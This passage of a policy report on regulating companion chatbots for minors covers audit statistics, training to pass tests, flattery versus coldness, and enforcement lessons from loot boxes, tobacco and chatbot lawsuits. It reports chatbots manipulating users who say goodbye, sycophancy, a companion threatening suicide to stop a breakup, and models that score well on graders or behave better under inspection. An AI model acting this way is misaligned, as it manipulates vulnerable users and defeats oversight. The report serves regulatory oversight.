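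When manipulative replies are rare, most of the replies a grader flags can be harmless. Suppose that 0.5% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative, and that a grader catches 80% of those but wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies. In 1,000 replies it will flag about 14, of which only 4 are manipulative. People should therefore read every flagged reply, along with a random sample of the others to see what the grader missed.

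### A thousand goodbyes

If an auditor ends 1,000 simulated conversations with a companion app by saying goodbye and finds 37 manipulative replies, the estimated rate is 3.7%. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.037 × 0.963 / 1,000), or about 1.2 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 2.5% to 4.9%. If the company updates its model and a second audit finds 50, the chatbot may have become worse, but chance could also explain the difference.

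Now suppose the auditor finds no manipulative replies in 1,000 goodbyes. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which is still 5% when p is 0.3%. The true rate could therefore be about 0.3%, and at that rate an app that handles ten million goodbyes would send 30,000 manipulative replies. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean replies. Flourish produced no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes in the farewell study, so its limit is 1.5%.

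No sample can show that a chatbot never replies manipulatively when a user says goodbye, so an audit can't confirm compliance with a law that allows no such replies. A legislature could set a maximum rate, such as 1%. If an auditor tested 1,000 goodbyes, she could be 95% confident that the rate was below 1% only if she found four or fewer manipulative replies. But a company with a true rate of 0.5% would fail that test more than half the time by chance. Larger samples protect careful companies as well as children, since the same company would almost always pass a test of 10,000 goodbyes.

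These calculations assume that the sample resembles real use. An auditor who tests a thousand goodbyes to one character learns little about the millions of others on a catalogue app. An average can also hide how a chatbot treats the users who matter most. If it responds manipulatively to half the goodbyes from the most dependent 2% of users and to none of the others, its overall rate is 1%. A sample of 1,000 goodbyes that mirrored the user base would include about 20 from that group. An auditor who simulates the users can instead run 500 conversations with dependent ones and report their rate separately.

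### Training to pass the test

Once a company knows how a regulator will test its chatbot, it can train for the test. Pulipaka and colleagues warn against using their grader as a reward, because a model would learn to score well on the grader's version of the rules, which is not quite the same as being honest. Similarly, when Williams and colleagues mixed safety examples into training on user feedback, scores on safety tests improved but the harmful behaviour they were studying hardly decreased.

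A company could also make its app behave better when it seems to be under inspection, as software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did during emissions tests. A chatbot might do this without anyone intending it if the simulated teenagers used in tests write in a recognisable style.

Regulators can make both kinds of gaming the test harder by writing new scenarios for each audit, keeping them secret, and testing the released app through ordinary accounts. They should also compare the results with real use. The company could run the same grader on a random sample of real goodbyes, under the auditor's supervision, and hand over only the counts. If the rate is 0.5% in the test and 6% in real conversations, the test no longer shows how the app behaves with real users.

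California's law partly addresses this by requiring companies to list the public benchmarks they consulted for their risk assessments and, if they used nothing else, to explain why. Training for a test is harmless if the test covers enough, since a chatbot that lets every kind of simulated teenager leave will probably let real ones leave too. It is most dangerous when the test is short, public and never changes.

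### Losing warmth along with flattery

A company can reduce flattery by making its chatbot cold. Pulipaka and colleagues scored whether replies gave in to pressure and whether they acknowledged what the user had shared. When they told Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first, its sycophancy rate fell from 64.4% to 7.4%, but its failures to respond properly to users' feelings rose from 5.5% to 41.8%. A regulator that measured only flattery would miss that rise. The connection also seems to work in the other direction. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* whose title states that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

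The trade-off is not fixed. A third instruction, which asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth, reduced Gemini's sycophancy to 24.9%, and Gemini failed to respond to feelings no more often than at the start. The same instruction cut sycophancy by about half or more in the three other models. The researchers had tuned the instruction against their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

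New York's law penalises flattery but not coldness, which gives a cautious company a reason to choose a colder chatbot, even for a teenager who has just said she is being bullied. Audits should therefore report scores for both flattery and coldness.

### Relationships longer than the test

Existing tests are much shorter than a user's relationship with a companion app. The farewell study used four exchanges before each goodbye, ImpactBench up to six and SAFE-Teen up to 20. Yet behaviour can deteriorate within a few messages. In FIGS, 94% of the sycophancy failures that the grader cited came after the chatbot's first reply.

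Some behaviour may appear only after weeks of use. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were between 18 and 25, 13 of whom shared parts of their chat histories. Companions pushed the relationship forward, started unwanted sexual exchanges and provoked arguments. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships, so the study can't show how common such behaviour is. But a test with four messages and a goodbye would probably miss it.

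An auditor could run longer tests by keeping 50 simulated teenagers in daily contact with an app for three months. At 20 messages a day each, that comes to 90,000 messages, which a language model can write cheaply. But the number of relationships matters more than the number of messages, because even if none of the 50 relationships ended in a threat, the true share that do could still be about 6%. Auditors could supplement these tests with chat histories that families choose to share and with the incident reports that California will require companies to accept from the public. They could turn each serious case into a new test scenario.

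California's memory rule should also make short tests more informative. If a chatbot starts each conversation with a child without using earlier ones, a new test account is much more like a real child's account. But parents can turn memory on, and 16- and 17-year-olds can reopen old conversations. Companies can also give 16- and 17-year-olds memory by default if they have effective controls to stop it from weakening their child safety measures. Auditors should run their longest tests on accounts that imitate these users.

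## Enforcement, self-regulation and lawsuits

A test that finds a chatbot flattering children protects them only if someone then makes the company change the chatbot. Whether that happens depends mostly on four things: whether anyone looks for breaches, whether breaking the rule costs a company more than obeying it, whether the regulator has enough staff to pursue offenders, and whether someone controls how the product reaches its users. Belgium's ban on loot boxes carried a severe penalty but had very little else to support enforcement.

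### Belgium's loot box ban

In April 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that paid loot boxes were games of chance. *Research Report on Loot Boxes* (Naessens, 2018) compared four games with the definition in Belgium's gambling act, which requires a game, a stake, a possible win or loss, and an element of chance. The 1999 act already prohibited unlicensed games of chance (Taylor Wessing, 2025), so Belgium needed no new law. The justice minister warned that offenders risked five years in prison and fines of up to €800,000, or double that if minors were among the players.

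According to MCV's *Belgium isn't enforcing loot box ban, claims research study*, EA, Valve, Nintendo and Psyonix stopped selling loot boxes in Belgium in response to the ban, and Activision Blizzard kept one new game out of the country.

Xiao's *Breaking Ban* examined the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Belgium four years after the announcement. Despite the ban, 82 of them sold loot boxes, including 80.2% of the games rated suitable for 12-year-olds. Xiao had published the predictions and methods before collecting any data, which makes it harder to adjust a study to fit its results.

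In *Loot boxes remain prevalent in Belgium despite their "ban"*, Karhulahti (2022), who handled the study's peer review, warned against treating the study's findings as proof that the ban was ineffective. Finland has required cyclists to wear helmets since 2003 without fining those who don't, and helmet use has still risen from 35% to 60%. The comparison is fair for habits that spread slowly, but a game company earns money from every month it delays complying. Karhulahti's stronger caution is that researchers disagree about what counts as a loot box, so a narrower definition would give a lower figure.

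A ban that only some companies obey can also reward those that ignore it. Xiao argues that games from less scrupulous companies may replace those that leave the market, and that parents may wrongly believe the law is protecting their children. One of the study's reviewers replied that when games that comply are removed, the rest automatically rise in the rankings, even if they gain no players.

Some players got round the ban. *Counterplay* (Denoo, Dupont and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 2,289 pupils aged 11 to 18 in Flemish schools and asked those who had recently bought or opened loot boxes how they had done so. Of the 453 who gave usable answers, 124 described a way around the ban. The most common method, named by 59 pupils, was to change the account's country, usually to the Netherlands. Another 32 used a virtual private network, and others bought codes from resellers or got friends abroad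 to buy for them. A few bought vouchers in supermarkets.

These 124 pupils reported more symptoms of gaming disorder and riskier loot box use than the others, so the ban was least effective for those who needed it most. But they were a small part of the sample, and many Belgian teenagers did not need such tricks because the games on their phones still sold loot boxes.

Technical barriers stopped some purchases. When Denoo and colleagues bought codes for FIFA's in-game currency from resellers, the PlayStation code added nothing to their balance, while the PC code worked even on an account registered in Belgium.

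### Why the Belgian regulator did not act

The Gaming Commission had 33 staff, down from 41 in 2011, and only five worked on the control team, according to The Brussels Times' *'Toothless tiger'*. Besides video games, they had to oversee nine casinos, 175 gaming halls, 4,667 bars with gambling machines and some 60 gambling websites.

The commission also struggled to collect its fines. Over five years it received about €628,000 of the nearly €6 million it had imposed. *Belgian gambling regulator is getting fed up with its regulatory burdens* (SBC News, 2025) reported that the commission issued €4.6 million in fines in 2024 and collected €27,525, or 0.6%. That year it paid the national bank for credit checks on gamblers, which cost more than 16 times what it collected in fines.

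Most of these fines were against foreign gambling websites, but it would be just as hard to collect from a foreign game company with no Belgian assets. At the 2024 collection rate of 0.6%, a €100,000 fine costs the offender €600 on average. If the regulator catches one offender in ten, the expected cost of breaking the law is €60.

The average does not show the large difference between companies. A well-known company with European offices would have to pay the whole fine, and its reputation would suffer too. This probably explains why EA and Nintendo obeyed while many smaller companies did not.

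### What has happened in Belgium since

Roblox and Empires & Puzzles both took steps to comply within two months of Xiao's results appearing, according to Xiao's *The Belgian 'ban' on loot boxes did NOT work*. The justice minister accepted the findings. The timing suggests that one researcher with a phone, helped by some press coverage, got the companies to act after the regulator had left them alone for four years.

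The regulator itself no longer supports the ban. In September 2022 it called a general ban "difficult to enforce" and suggested allowing some loot boxes under set conditions. In December 2024 it concluded that a ban was "not desirable".

Belgium's loot box ban seems to have had little effect on advertisers. For *Assessing the landscape of illegal advertising of loot boxes in Belgium*, Petrovskaya, Xiao and colleagues (2025) searched Meta's advertising library for games known to contain loot boxes. Of the 176 they found that had advertised in Belgium or in the Netherlands, where loot boxes are legal, 172 had advertised in Belgium. *Widespread Illegal Advertising of Loot Boxes and Social Casino Games in Belgium* (Xiao, Petrovskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that Belgians viewed the advertisements it examined more than 4.5 million times, and that people under 21 accounted for 1.26 million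 of those views.

A private lawsuit then tested whether the app store was responsible for a game's loot boxes. A player of *Top War: Battle Game* sued Apple, not the game's developer, for €67,813. Vixio's *Belgium Loot-Box Ruling Could Be Bad News For Digital Platforms* (2025) reported that a court in Antwerp confirmed in January 2025 that paid loot boxes were illegal and referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. The parties soon settled, so the Court of Justice never answered. A ruling against Apple could have had more effect than fines on developers, because Apple can remove a game from every Belgian iPhone user's store at once.

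### Self-regulation in Britain

Britain asked the games industry to regulate itself. In July 2023 the trade body Ukie published 11 principles and gave companies a year to adopt them. *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund) tested three of the principles on the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games, once during that year and again after the deadline. In January 2024, 83 of the games contained loot boxes, almost exactly the share Xiao had found in Belgium, where they were banned.

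| Principle | January 2024 | From July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Get a parent's consent before under-18s buy loot boxes | 0% | 0% |
| Say on the store page that the game has loot boxes | 9.6% | 23.5% |
| Publish the odds for every loot box found | 13.3% | 8.6% |

The figures for parental consent exclude games that blocked players who said they were 17. Counting those games as compliant would raise the shares to 9.8% and 12.5%, but most of them let the player try another age.

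Three weeks before the deadline, Xiao and Lund sent Ukie and the government a list of games that broke the disclosure rules, with screenshots. When they checked again, 11 of the 72 games that had not mentioned loot boxes on their store pages now mentioned them, partly because of complaints in other countries. None of the 70 games that had failed to publish all their odds had since published them. Every game on the list that still sold loot boxes was breaking at least one rule, and all of these games were still available in Apple's store.

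Mobilegamer.biz reported that Ukie had warned of "severe fines" and removal from app stores, but Ukie's principles gave it no power to impose either. It relied on app stores and ratings bodies to enforce them, and those organisations' own rules covered only some of the principles. No store or ratings body required parental consent, so nobody could punish a company for ignoring that principle.

Ukie questioned the study's methods and motives, and some of its objections have substance. The test left out Apple's parental controls, so a child whose parents must approve every purchase would be better protected than the 0% suggests. In Dienes (2024), *Does self regulation by gaming companies for the use of loot boxes work?*, reviewers of the study's design also pointed out that many top games come from companies outside Ukie, and that counting every game equally ignores how many people play each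 one. But these objections don't explain why so few companies added a sentence to a store page. Xiao has written or co-written most of the compliance studies on loot boxes, so checks by unconnected researchers would be valuable.

The British government has since reached a milder version of the same conclusion. DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) reports research in which 45% of nearly 2,500 children had spent money on loot boxes. A third of parents lacked even a basic understanding of them. Xiao contributed to the research as a paid consultant. Ukie has agreed to a new plan covering age checks, risk awareness, clearer information and monitoring. Tupikova's *UK Loot Box Plan* (2026) reports that ministers will consider legislation if progress lags. Companies may reasonably doubt this threat, because the previous government made much the same one in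 2022.

### Newer loot box rules

Since September 2024, Australia has required newly classified games with paid loot boxes to carry at least an M rating. M means a game is not recommended for under-15s, but a shop can still sell it to a 12-year-old. Europe's ratings body, PEGI, now generally rates such games 16. Steininger (2026) reported in *Paid Random Items* that PEGI began applying this to some digital games already on sale in October 2026, and VGC's *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026) names two of the best known. Of the 41 games with loot boxes in Britain's top 50 in January 2024, 40 were still in the top 100 six months later, so a rule for new releases alone would take years to reach most players.

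Brazil went further by banning loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them. The law took effect in March 2026 and allows fines of up to 10% of a company's Brazilian revenue. There appears to be no published count of how many games have complied, and Belgium's experience is a reason to want one soon. In November 2026, the European Commission proposed a similar ban on sales to under-18s, but the European Parliament and member states must still agree on it, according to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026).

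The United States acted against a single company, the developer of *Genshin Impact*. In January 2025 the company agreed to pay $20 million to settle charges brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer regulator. It also agreed not to sell loot boxes to under-16s without a parent's consent. The payment was small compared with the billions of dollars the game has earned. The settlement order is more useful than the payment because the FTC can seek further penalties if the company breaks it, but the order doesn't bind any other developer.

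### What the tobacco settlement achieved

Smokers sued American tobacco companies from the 1950s onwards and nearly always lost, largely because juries felt that they had chosen to smoke. In the 1990s the states sued for the cost of treating sick smokers, and the companies could not blame the states for that choice. In November 1998 the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. The other four had already settled separately.

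The tobacco companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to keep paying after that. They gave up cartoon characters, billboards and most branded merchandise, and paid for the foundation that ran the "truth" campaign. They also had to publish millions of pages of internal documents that researchers still use, including plans for recruiting young smokers.

The companies passed the cost on to smokers and immediately raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. A pack cost a little over $2, so this first rise was about 20%. The share of American high school students who had smoked in the past month fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 21.9% in 2003. If a 10% price rise cuts the number of young smokers by 5%, as in some estimates for tobacco taxes, the first rise would have brought the share down to about 33%, accounting for roughly a quarter of the fall.

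The rest is harder to attribute to a single cause. States were raising tobacco taxes, prices kept rising, and the "truth" campaign had begun. Because every state had settled, researchers had no unaffected states for comparison. The marketing limits probably contributed less than their prominence suggests, since tobacco companies more than doubled their marketing spending between 1998 and 2003. Most of the increase went on discounts, which offset part of the price rise.

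States have spent only a few per cent of their tobacco income on preventing smoking. The settlement payments also shrink when cigarette sales fall, which gave states a financial interest in continued smoking. A settlement with a chatbot company should avoid tying payments to future use.

### Juul

The e-cigarette company Juul has agreed to pay more than $1 billion to nearly all US states, and large sums to families and school districts. Several settlements bar it from using social media influencers or young-looking models in its marketing.

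Teenage vaping began to fall before the settlements, which makes them less likely to be the cause. The share of high school students who vaped dropped by more than a quarter, to 19.6%, in 2020, and Juul first settled with a state in June 2021. The company had stopped advertising in America and withdrawn its fruit and mint flavours in late 2019, when the first state suits were already under way. Fear of litigation, the threat of federal action and a widely publicised outbreak of lung injuries among people who vaped may all have contributed to those decisions.

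The settlements also bound only Juul. Many of the disposable e-cigarettes that replaced it came from Chinese companies that American courts could not easily reach.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024, eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. The companies agreed to settle with her and several other families in January 2026, without disclosing the terms. By then Character.AI had introduced a separate model for minors and reports for parents, and had finally banned minors from open-ended chat. Lawsuits were probably an important reason for these changes, but regulators and legislators were also pressing the company.

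Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that the company's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but never ended a conversation or alerted anyone. OpenAI denies responsibility, arguing that he evaded its safeguards and that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help. The company introduced parental controls a month after the suit. No jury appears to have reached a verdict in a lawsuit over a death linked to a chatbot.

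If the allegation about flagged messages is true, OpenAI had detected the danger and knew more about it than any outside inspector could have learned. A jury would have to decide what the company should have done and whether the chatbot caused the death. Causation is difficult to determine when a teenager was already in distress.

In a consumer protection case, a state can argue that a company misled the public about safety, and it usually does not have to prove that the product caused a particular death to win. Levy reported that eight states sued OpenAI on these grounds in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Florida had sued OpenAI in June, according to Tech Policy Press. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026.

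These cases could expose how companies train their chatbots, because lawyers can demand training records and internal messages that outside testers never see. But a confidential settlement can keep those records secret, and families who need money or want to avoid a trial have good reason to accept one. States are better placed to insist that companies publish the records, as they did with tobacco.

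Character.AI's bankruptcy has exposed another weakness of lawsuits. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses private suits against a company, though not a state's action to enforce its laws. A buyer can often take over the business without being liable for past claims, so the app keeps running while injured families share the sale proceeds with other creditors.

### Inquiries and fines by regulators

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and Snap, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from them. It used its power to study industries, so the inquiry itself carries no penalty, but the findings can inform later cases.

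Italy's data protection authority acted faster. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's developer, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check ages. Two years later it fined Luka €5 million and found that the age checks Luka had since added were still inadequate. The company responded to the order within days, but nobody seems to have checked how many Italian children the app still reached.

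### What each tool needs

| Tool | What it needs to work | Where it is weakest |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | Staff to find breaches, and an offender whose money the state can reach | Companies with no local assets |
| Private suits | A person with provable harm and a solvent defendant | Small harms spread over many users |
| Independent audits | Access to the live app and the company's records, and an auditor the company can't dismiss | Companies that never submit to one |
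| Licensing | A way to block unlicensed suppliers | Foreign websites |
| Removal from app stores | A store that is willing to act or legally has to | Chatbots that run in a browser |

An app store can also remove an app in a day, whereas Garcia's case took 15 months to settle. But sudden removal would leave some teenagers without a companion they rely on. A regulator could first order the store to block new downloads and give existing users a few weeks' notice, unless the app is dangerous enough to justify closing it at once.

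If a company needs a licence, a regulator can stop it from trading without having to collect any money from it, and Tobacco 21 laws had better results in states that licensed retailers. But an American state that required a licence to operate a chatbot would face a serious free speech challenge. Levy reports that New York's law could lead to a chatbot's closure after a violation, which would have a similar effect without requiring permission in advance.

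App stores have the widest reach, but they earn commission on the purchases that a regulator may want to stop. In Britain and Belgium, Apple left popular games on sale despite well-documented breaches. Legislators should therefore make a store liable if it keeps offering an app after a regulator has notified it of a violation. Requiring stores to inspect every chatbot's conversations would be far more intrusive, and the stores would probably do it badly.

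### Who pays the auditor and the regulator

An auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this with factories in Gujarat, India, which normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

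California could copy this arrangement for its chatbot audits. Companies would pay into a fund, the state would choose the auditor, and a second team would rerun a sample of the tests. The second team would matter more here because measuring flattery takes more judgement than measuring smoke, which gives an auditor more room to be lenient.

Regulators also need secure funding. Companies could pay an annual fee based on their number of users, much as British gambling companies fund the Gambling Commission through licence fees. But funding alone may not prevent staff shortages. The Belgian regulator blamed part of its shortage on relying on a government department for recruitment, so a chatbot regulator should be able to hire its own engineers.

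### Small foreign apps and models on a user's own device

A regulator could not hope to sue every small foreign company that makes a companion app, but it can reach many of them through the businesses they depend on, such as app stores, payment companies, advertising networks and model suppliers. Each of these routes has limits. Cutting off payments does little to a free app, and a company that loses its model supplier can switch to an open model, whose files anyone can download.

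A law can also require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, as South Korea now does for larger game companies. That gives the regulator someone to fine, but a company willing to ignore the main rules may ignore this one too.

Nearly all these tools are ineffective against an open model running on a teenager's own computer. There is no account to check or close, and no company sees the conversation. The user can write the persona and remove any safety instruction. No company measures how long the user stays, so the model is not being trained on that data to increase engagement, but there is also no one monitoring the conversation who might notice a crisis.

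Running a model at home currently takes some technical skill and a decent computer, which limits how many young people do it. The Belgian survey suggests that those who make the effort may include some of the most vulnerable. Phone apps that run a local model behind a simple chat screen remove the need for skill, but app stores can give them an age rating or remove them. Legislators can reasonably regulate such apps and accept that they won't stop a determined 17-year-old from running a model at home. Trying to do so would mean inspecting private computers or restricting open models for everyone, which would be far out of proportion to the small group of users it would reach.
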